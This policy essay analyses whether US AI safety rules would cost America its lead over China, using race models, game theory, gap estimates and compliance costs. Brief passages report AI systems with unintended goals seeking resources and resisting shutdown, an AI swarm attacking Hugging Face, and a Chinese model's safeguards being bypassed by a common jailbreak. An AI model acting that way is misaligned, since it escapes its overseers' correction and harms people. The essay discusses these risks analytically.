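Anthropic partly agrees with the doubters. It writes that the word "race" gives "the false impression that there is a finish line", and it expects a continuing contest in which China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. But it also argues that more chips produce better algorithms and eventually a durable lead. It says Chinese companies have stayed close through smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation attacks. If it is right about the cause, stricter controls might make American leads last longer, though so far those leads have eroded.

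A short lead can still be valuable. Firefox's developers had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A hostile government with the same head start could have used those bugs to attack. That would be serious, but far less harmful than permanent domination. Estimates of the danger should therefore use a smaller *L* for a lead of a few months, even if such a lead is much more likely.

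### Why a decisive lead would be dangerous to pursue

If the United States came close to a decisive advantage, China would have a reason to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were nearing AGI.

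Rendall and colleagues are unsure how likely this is. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over research that seemed harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and China might take a similar risk if it could see that American AI was rapidly improving itself. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so each side might also misjudge the other's strength and enter a war it wrongly expected to win.

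In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use this danger to argue against racing. A race seems necessary to people who believe that superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this belief is true, a race would also be extremely dangerous, because it would increase the risks of war, of losing control of the system, and of whoever controls it ending democracy at home.

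The argument is most effective against people who want America to race for a decisive advantage. It is weaker against someone who thinks China will race whatever America does, because that person can accept all three dangers and still want America to gain that advantage first. It also doesn't apply to the more ordinary competition over exports and cyber defence that Anthropic describes.

### Who would control the winning system

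Winning the race is valuable only if the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the world also assume that operators can control the system. Others who expect equally fast progress think the system will escape control, in which case it makes little difference which country built it.

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that looks right. Rendall and colleagues explain that this leaves it largely unclear why a system behaves well, and that systems with very different goals can behave identically in training. A system with goals its developers didn't intend would have reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, since both would help with almost any goal.

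None of this makes a loss of control certain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Greater haste would still increase the risk, partly because developers would cut testing short. Racing governments also have more reason to keep their work secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes.

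Amodei thinks that Chinese developers might lose control of their AI, and that if they don't, their government might dominate everyone else. Bauschard quotes the passage where Amodei says this and accuses him of contradicting himself by warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would obey China. These are separate possibilities, so the passage doesn't contradict itself. Amodei's more serious mistake is to treat American companies as already preventing the alignment risks, although an OpenAI swarm had recently attacked Hugging Face.

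### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than haste

Anthropic offers two reasons to fear a Chinese lead more than an American one. The first is political. China's government already uses facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people in Xinjiang, and better AI would make such control easier and more thorough. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable, but point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator.

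Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies take less care. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The American government's testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence about misuse but much weaker evidence about whether a company could control a superintelligent system, because a developer whose models refuse every malicious request might still be unable to control such a system.

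Someone can accept both reasons without rejecting a safety rule. Suppose an American lead brings a 10% chance of catastrophe with hasty development and a 5% chance under the rule. Suppose also that a Chinese lead brings a 20% chance of catastrophe, and that Chinese dominance without a catastrophe would be half as bad as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe counts as 1, the expected harm from a Chinese lead is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.05 from an American lead under the rule.

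The rule reduces the expected harm by 0.05 if America keeps its lead, but each percentage point of *q* adds 0.0055, so the rule is worth adopting if *q* is below about 9%. A legislator could expect a Chinese lead to be twelve times as harmful as a careful American one and still support a rule with a 1.5% chance of changing the leader.

### A model of leads, enmity and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) presents a mathematical model of how a race affects safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

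A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win by choosing just under *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore cut safety to win if

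*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*.

To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety level at or below *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, its safety level can be at most 0.2, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.4, its safety level can rise to 0.5. Doubling the lead would raise the limit as much as halving the enmity.

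This result supports Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's view that a bigger lead leaves more room for safety, but it also supports those on the other side of the debate who want to reduce hostility between the two countries. Talk of a race may increase the danger by making defeat seem as bad as extinction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

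The model also implies, surprisingly, that a safety rule can reduce the risk of disaster even if it makes the leader lose. Suppose a law forced the leader in the first example to choose a safety level of 1. The follower could then win with a safety level of almost 0.8, because it would no longer have to hurry. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 20%. The leader would still oppose the law, since its own payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0, but anyone who didn't mind which team won would be much safer.

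Real races are more complicated than the model. Safety work can make a product more useful, teams don't know exactly how far ahead they are, and a country that comes second may catch up later. The model also doesn't show whether China would take more care if it had more time. It mainly shows that a rule can reduce the risk of disaster even if it makes a country lose its lead, so the case against the rule depends on how much worse a Chinese victory would be.

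A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to take safety measures. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would, since the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment. Amodei's version of the argument at least limits how long a safety measure can take. If American companies are several months ahead, as Anthropic estimated in May 2026, then on his view they can adopt one that takes a few weeks and still keep their lead. People who want a lead for the sake of safety should therefore be able to say how large it must be before they would give up some of it.

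### Whether an agreement is possible

The race argument is weaker if the United States and China can slow down together. Each country's willingness to do so depends on what it expects to gain by racing alone.

Suppose each country gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races. Each does best by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma*. If racing alone were worth 5, the countries would face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, so trust alone would not give them a reason to hold back.

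Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, because a country that raced alone might start a war or lose control of its own system. If leaders instead believe that the winner would safely rule the world, they face a prisoner's dilemma and need an agreement with penalties. Disagreements about alignment therefore affect how easily the two countries could reach an agreement.

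*Verification* means checking that the other side is keeping its promises. In a trust dilemma it doesn't have to be perfect, because each country only needs to be confident enough that the other is holding back. Inspectors could start with computer chips, since developers need very large numbers of them to train the most capable models and only a few companies make the best ones. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

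Anthropic's evidence of smuggling also shows how hard this would be. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and Chinese companies reportedly train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. If the United States cannot track chips its own companies design, it may struggle to count them all under a treaty. Inspectors with access to Chinese data centres would find this easier, but China would have to let them in and would probably demand the same access in America.

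Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware, so counting chips may work only for a limited time. They see more hope in joint research on AI safety. If both countries knew how to align an advanced system, whichever deployed one first would be more likely to do it safely. Such research needs little verification because each side benefits from using the results, although some results might also help a rival build more capable models.

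Anthropic thinks talks about safety will go best while the United States is far ahead. Aschenbrenner similarly wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear America would win. A large lead would give America more to offer, but it would also give China a reason to suspect the deal was meant to keep it behind. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused.

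The belief that no agreement is possible can also be self-fulfilling. If American officials never make an offer because they expect China to refuse, they will not find out whether it would have accepted. So anyone who uses this premise to oppose a safety measure should be able to say what the United States has proposed and how China replied.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials argued that Washington could also learn about China's progress and weaknesses from such talks, which would be useful even to someone who cared only about winning the AI race.

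The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry announced it on 24 September. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and promised one "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

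It is unclear whether the November session took place. Abiri's Caixin article on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it on 24 November as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen five days earlier, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that competition between the countries would not affect this agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

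The incident channel is also vague. The governments have not made clear what counts as an incident, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

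EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for the U.S. and China to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. This counts against the assumption that China is the only obstacle to an agreement. But Xi's call is weak evidence that China would accept inspections, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to favour rules that might slow the leader.

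A hotline doesn't delay anyone's models, so it does little to change *q*. Another of Bessent's plans for the talks could matter more. Before the summit, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Abiri wants them to go further and discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both countries required similar tests, and each could check that the other was carrying them out, an American testing rule would no longer give China extra time to catch up.

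## China's aims in AI and its distance from the American frontier

China's government wants to lead the world in AI, but its published plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy and barely mention superintelligence. Most recent estimates put China's best models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Whether China is pursuing the same goal as the United States, and is close enough to reach it first, depends a lot on whether that goal is superintelligence or widespread economic use of AI.

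### What the government's plans say

China's most comprehensive AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through one industry after another, as the 2015 Internet+ initiative tried to do with the internet. Its most urgent goals are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Those inventions changed the balance of power between countries, but none gave its inventors lasting control over everyone else.

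China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording as a sign that the government hasn't committed to any particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI is also vaguer than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could equally describe a system useful in many industries or one that matches people at most intellectual work.

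China could have little interest in superintelligence and still want to beat America at getting other countries to rely on its technology. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that foreign users come to depend on Chinese technology. David Sacks has a similar idea of victory for America, in which foreign users depend on American technology.

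State money seems to serve the same goal. According to the committees, the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses, and state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power help keep them going. But the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require, according to Transformer. Rendall and colleagues note that an American body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended such an attempt in 2024, calling for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

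### What Chinese laboratories want

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Alibaba have spoken of pursuing AGI, but they have much less money for it than their American competitors. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Money is an imperfect measure of ambition, though, because American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips however much they want to spend. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks these limits and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on efficiency, adoption and uses in the physical world.

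Some Chinese scientists also disagree with the usual view in Silicon Valley that more computing power will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, argue that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If Chinese companies follow their advice, they may invest in robots where American companies would build larger data centres.

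In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), the analyst Paul Triolo wrote that all the companies building China's most advanced models were civilian, with few or no military links. That claim now looks too strong, because the American government has put Zhipu on its trade blacklist and the House committees devote an annex of their report to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. A company can sell to an army, as American companies do, without trying to build superintelligence.

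### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race to a decisive strategic advantage is largely a Western story. Transformer's history, written by one of his co-authors, supports this view by citing the wording of China's plans, its lack of a national computing project and its laboratories' modest spending. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, told Transformer that he doesn't see an "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion.

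Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe how this could happen through a *security dilemma*, in which each country invests to protect itself, the other sees the investment as a threat, and both end up less secure.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. This also supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument, because a government that expected its best model to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to let its rivals have a copy.

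China's plans could change, however. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would suggest that officials are starting to see them as strategic assets. Triolo thought in 2025 that Chinese officials knew about the American belief in a decisive advantage but probably hadn't thought through its implications. More than a year has passed, and they may have done so since.

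Public documents cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme. But anyone who relies on this possibility needs some evidence for it, and Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is a reason to be cautious about such claims. A large secret programme would also need huge numbers of advanced chips, which China is short of.

A better reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that Chinese laboratories' capabilities matter more than the government's stated aims. A model that can repair software for a car factory can also look for flaws in an electricity company's systems. If a private Chinese company came close to AGI for commercial reasons, the government could take control of the work, whatever it had planned beforehand, and the US government could do the same with an American company.

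Chinese interest in the subject also seems to have grown in 2026. In December the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) asked in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* why American models had pulled ahead again. He suggested that *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps to build better AI, might now matter more than computing power or engineering efficiency. His article isn't government policy, but it describes the mechanism that led Aschenbrenner to expect a decisive lead.

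Rendall and colleagues concluded in their 2026 paper that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The public evidence supports this conclusion, including the word "yet". China is much more likely to be competing for foreign customers and military strength. Anyone who cites China's aims to oppose a safety measure should therefore say which of these contests the measure would affect.

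### How to measure a gap in months

Researchers usually measure China's lag by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, scored about 144 on it. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking scored about 145 when it was released that July, so a Chinese company matched Google's score four months later.

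The US government's testing centre uses a similar method, which comes from the design of school exams. CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability, *θ*, and each task a difficulty, *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, so it learns more about a strong model from a hard task than from an easy one that every strong model solves. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, an OpenAI model from eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving.

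These are backward-looking gaps. A forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach the level America has now, and it is longer if the American models are improving faster. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated both after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was about five months behind. But if trends continued, China would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The forward-looking gap matters more for the race argument because it estimates how long American progress would have to stop for China to catch up, but it is less certain because it is a forecast.

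### Why the estimates disagree

The estimated gap depends heavily on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers couldn't have trained on, so its estimate is probably better. But outsiders can't check the private tests, and the government has given CAISI a role in efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

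A new set of tests can change a model's ranking. Qi Ruifeng reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top Chinese model in December 2026, was 12th on the latest index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It had been fourth on the previous version, before the company added harder reasoning problems, real software projects and more private tests in October.

Some estimates express the gap as a percentage, which can make a large gap look small. Stanford University's AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June estimate of 6%, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October.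 In CAISI's results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private programming test it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

A country can also lead in one skill while trailing in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the parts of websites that users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). A week after the release, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind at hacking. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5 (UK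 AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Public tests miss models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, according to scaling01, who thinks American laboratories were holding back even better models that summer. Chinese companies also hold models back. In August, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was very good at exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The delay is a small counterexample to the belief that Chinese developers never slow down for safety.

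Many people also confuse the gap between China and America with the gap between open and closed models, because the best Chinese models are mostly open and the best American ones are closed. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, half of CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Nathan Lambert wrote that Kimi K3 had cut one of these gaps from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

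Distillation also makes the scores harder to interpret. A model trained on an American model's answers in one field may come close to it there and remain weaker elsewhere. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak hacking results.

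### The latest figures

The table includes three more estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this June model was about as capable as an American one from December 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated how far open models trailed closed ones on cybersecurity. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap in months.

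| Date | Source | Comparison | Chinese or open models behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| April 2026 | Stanford AI Index, in Caixin Global | Best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
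| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models in general | Up to 9 months |
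| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis, in Qi Ruifeng | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 18 points (47 against 65) |

The gap seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026. The British institute estimated it at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The gap may have widened again since the summer, but the evidence is weaker because Artificial Analysis changed its tests and American companies released several new models in November.

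The House committees wrote in November that nobody could still assume that Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main example was a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which was five months older. That ability is worrying in a model anyone can download, but a gap of five months is hardly different from one of six. The committees' evidence better supports the conclusion that a model can be dangerous while it is months behind.

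### Chips, money and users

America's lead in computing power is much larger than its lead in models, if Anthropic is right that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chips affect both how good a model is and how many copies of it a country can run. If both countries had equally capable AI but America could run twenty times as many copies, America could get far more research or cyber defence from it. American companies also have more money, with $285.9 billion of private American investment in AI according to the Stanford AI Index. The Index also counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones.

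The same index put China ahead in scientific publications and robots. Arbel and Tokson expect energy and industrial capacity to eventually limit AI, and China has been expanding its power supply very quickly. China may also be harder to set back. Gul (2026) observes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the United States has three companies at the frontier, while China has dozens of strong ones that take turns in the lead.

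China is strongest in low-cost AI. The Center for a New American Security's *Red Lines*, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation (2026), put Chinese systems 3–12 months behind American ones but found that some cost up to 17 times less. The House committees reported that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, and they questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor about this. The committees concluded that America had no open model that could compete on price and performance.

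A country can lead in winning some kinds of customers even if its AI models are less capable. If the race is for customers, as Nathan Leamer believes, China is close enough to win a large share of them. But its main advantages in that race are low prices and open weights, and American companies wouldn't get lower prices or open weights by skipping safety tests on their most capable models.

### Whether an American slowdown would slow China too

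If Chinese progress depends on American progress, as some safety advocates argue, a safety measure could delay American AI without costing America its lead.

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, illustrates this dependence. It was the company's first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release itself that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, four months later.

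Chinese companies have also learned from American models. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way. Neither Anthropic nor the committees are neutral, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

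There is good evidence that Chinese laboratories can also make progress on their own. Lambert notes that DeepSeek released a reasoning model before many American companies did. He credits Kimi K3 to Moonshot AI's skill at scaling up known ingredients, such as data, algorithms and training environments, and a company can keep doing that whether or not Americans release anything new. American companies study Chinese work too. Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

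Since the autumn of 2025, Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index have risen faster than American ones, according to scaling01. If Chinese companies only repeated American progress after a delay, their scores should rise at the same speed. Distillation might explain the difference, but followers may also improve faster because they know which methods work, or because they train for well-known tests. scaling01 also looked at only the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories, which may have been lucky.

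Qi Ruifeng writes that American companies have been trying to limit the spread of their models' abilities. China seems to have fallen further behind since late 2026, as expected if its progress depends on those models, but too much else was changing for this to be a good test of that dependence. Ahmed also blames export controls and the state of China's own chips.

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, so nobody has yet seen what Chinese laboratories would do without an American leader to follow. A company that copies because it is cheaper may start to invent when there is nothing left to copy.

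Chinese AI progress seems most likely to depend partly on American progress. Suppose American companies slow down enough to reach each new level of capability three months late. If Chinese progress depends completely on theirs, China also arrives three months late and the American lead stays the same. If it doesn't depend on theirs at all, America loses three months of its lead. If half of the delay passes on to China, America loses a month and a half.

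A brief American pause might not slow a Chinese company at first, because a company that is six months behind still has six months of American progress to learn from. It would lose that help as it got closer to the frontier. Dependence on American models would therefore do more to stop China from overtaking America than from catching up.

The effect of a testing rule also depends on whether it delays research or only release. Chinese companies can't distil a model they can't access. If a developer tests a finished model for a month before releasing it, while continuing to work on the next one, its competitors have to wait an extra month to start copying it.

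## How much time safety rules cost

Most of the safety rules in force in 2026 probably delay American AI research by a few days at most. Rules that require government approval, or that limit how fast AI may improve, could delay it by months.

A rule can slow a developer down by using up money it would have spent on computing power, or by making it wait. Waiting is usually worse, because a rich company can hire more testers but can't recover a lost month. A company that delays only a release loses sales, but its researchers keep working. If its own staff can't use the new model either, research also slows, because AI companies now use each model to help build the next.

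| Measure | Main cost | Likely delay to release | Likely delay to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time | Little or none | Little or none |
| Testing before release | Testers and computing power | Days to weeks | Little, if training continues |
| Outside audits | Fees and staff time | None if yearly, weeks if before each release | Little |
| Government approval | Waiting | Weeks to months | Weeks to months, if it covers internal use |
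| Limits on pace | Lost progress | Months | Months |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Scott Alexander's estimate

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much safety laws would cut into the American lead. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. All three broadly require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test their models for dangerous abilities and tell the government what they find.

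Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests on public models. Alexander put their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, and allowed $25 million for a company that did the same work at higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to check where chips are, which he expected campaigners to ask for next.

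*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) had estimated that the tests would cost 0.12% as much as training Google's Gemini. Wilson's tests cost $235,000, about a hundredth of Alexander's figure, but Gemini cost $191 million to train. The two agree on the percentage because Alexander assumed both more expensive tests and a far more expensive model.

Alexander compared the 2% with America's advantage in computing power. He estimated that America has ten times as much as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If training costs 2% more, the advantage falls from 10 times to about 9.8 times.

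His figures also give an answer in days. Suppose every tenfold advantage is worth a time *T*, so that an advantage of *R* times is worth *T* × log₁₀ *R*. Raising the cost of training by a fraction *c* divides *R* by 1 + *c*, so the time lost is

*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*).

| Added cost of training | Time lost if *T* is one year | Time lost if *T* is two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
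| 2% | 3.1 days | 6.3 days |
| 10% | 15 days | 30 days |
| 25% | 35 days | 71 days |

In the formula, the time lost doesn't depend on the size of the American advantage, *R*. A 2% cost shortens the lead by three to six days whether America has ten times China's computing power or only twice as much, though losing six days matters more when the lead is short.

The lead looks shorter than Alexander assumed, since most recent estimates put it at four to nine months. One explanation is that Chinese companies make up the difference by copying, in which case the rules still shorten the lead by three to six days. Another is that ten times the computing power gives a lead of only four to nine months, in which case a 2% cost shortens it by one to two and a half days. Either way, the rules would add very little to *q*, the chance of changing the leader.

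The cost of training matters more. If a company spends only $1 billion on a model but pays the same $250 million for compliance as the large company in Alexander's example, its costs rise by 25% and it loses five to ten weeks. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a smaller company has less complexity to manage, but percentages calculated for the largest developers don't apply to everyone.

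### Where the calculation fails

The formula assumes that a rule costs money and that the money would otherwise have bought computing power. Alexander's 1% includes some delay, but he converted that delay into money first. A test that holds up research for two weeks sets the company back two weeks, even if the test itself costs little.

The formula leaves out time spent waiting for approval. Suppose a developer has to wait six months for a licence, and the paperwork adds 0.01% to the cost of training. The formula gives a loss of less than an hour, but if the company can't use the model while it waits, it loses six months, which could be the whole American lead.

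The effect of unclear liability is also hard to express as a percentage. A developer that doesn't know which harms it would have to pay for might test for another month, cancel a product or ignore the risk. Lawyers and insurers could better estimate the liability once courts had decided a few cases, but the first companies would have to guess.

Alexander also expected the next round of demands to cause about as little delay as the first. By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed licences and limits on the growth of capabilities. His estimate is still a good reason to think that SB 53 and the RAISE Act cause little delay, but supporters of the newer bills can't rely on it.

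### Delays since the rules took effect

The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can observe its effects yet. None of the three laws makes developers wait a fixed time before releasing a model.

There is little public evidence on how much time compliance has taken, but companies were doing much of the required work before the laws existed. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers already had the federal testing centre, CAISI, evaluate models before deployment, and that American companies had signed the EU's code of practice. A law that requires what a company already does takes little extra time to follow, but it also adds less safety.

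The gap between American and Chinese models seems to have narrowed during SB 53's first six months and may have widened since. Neither change is good evidence for or against the law, because new models, new tests and chip supplies also affected the gap.

The clearest delays came from the White House. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It lifted them on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day, after a delay of 19 days (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

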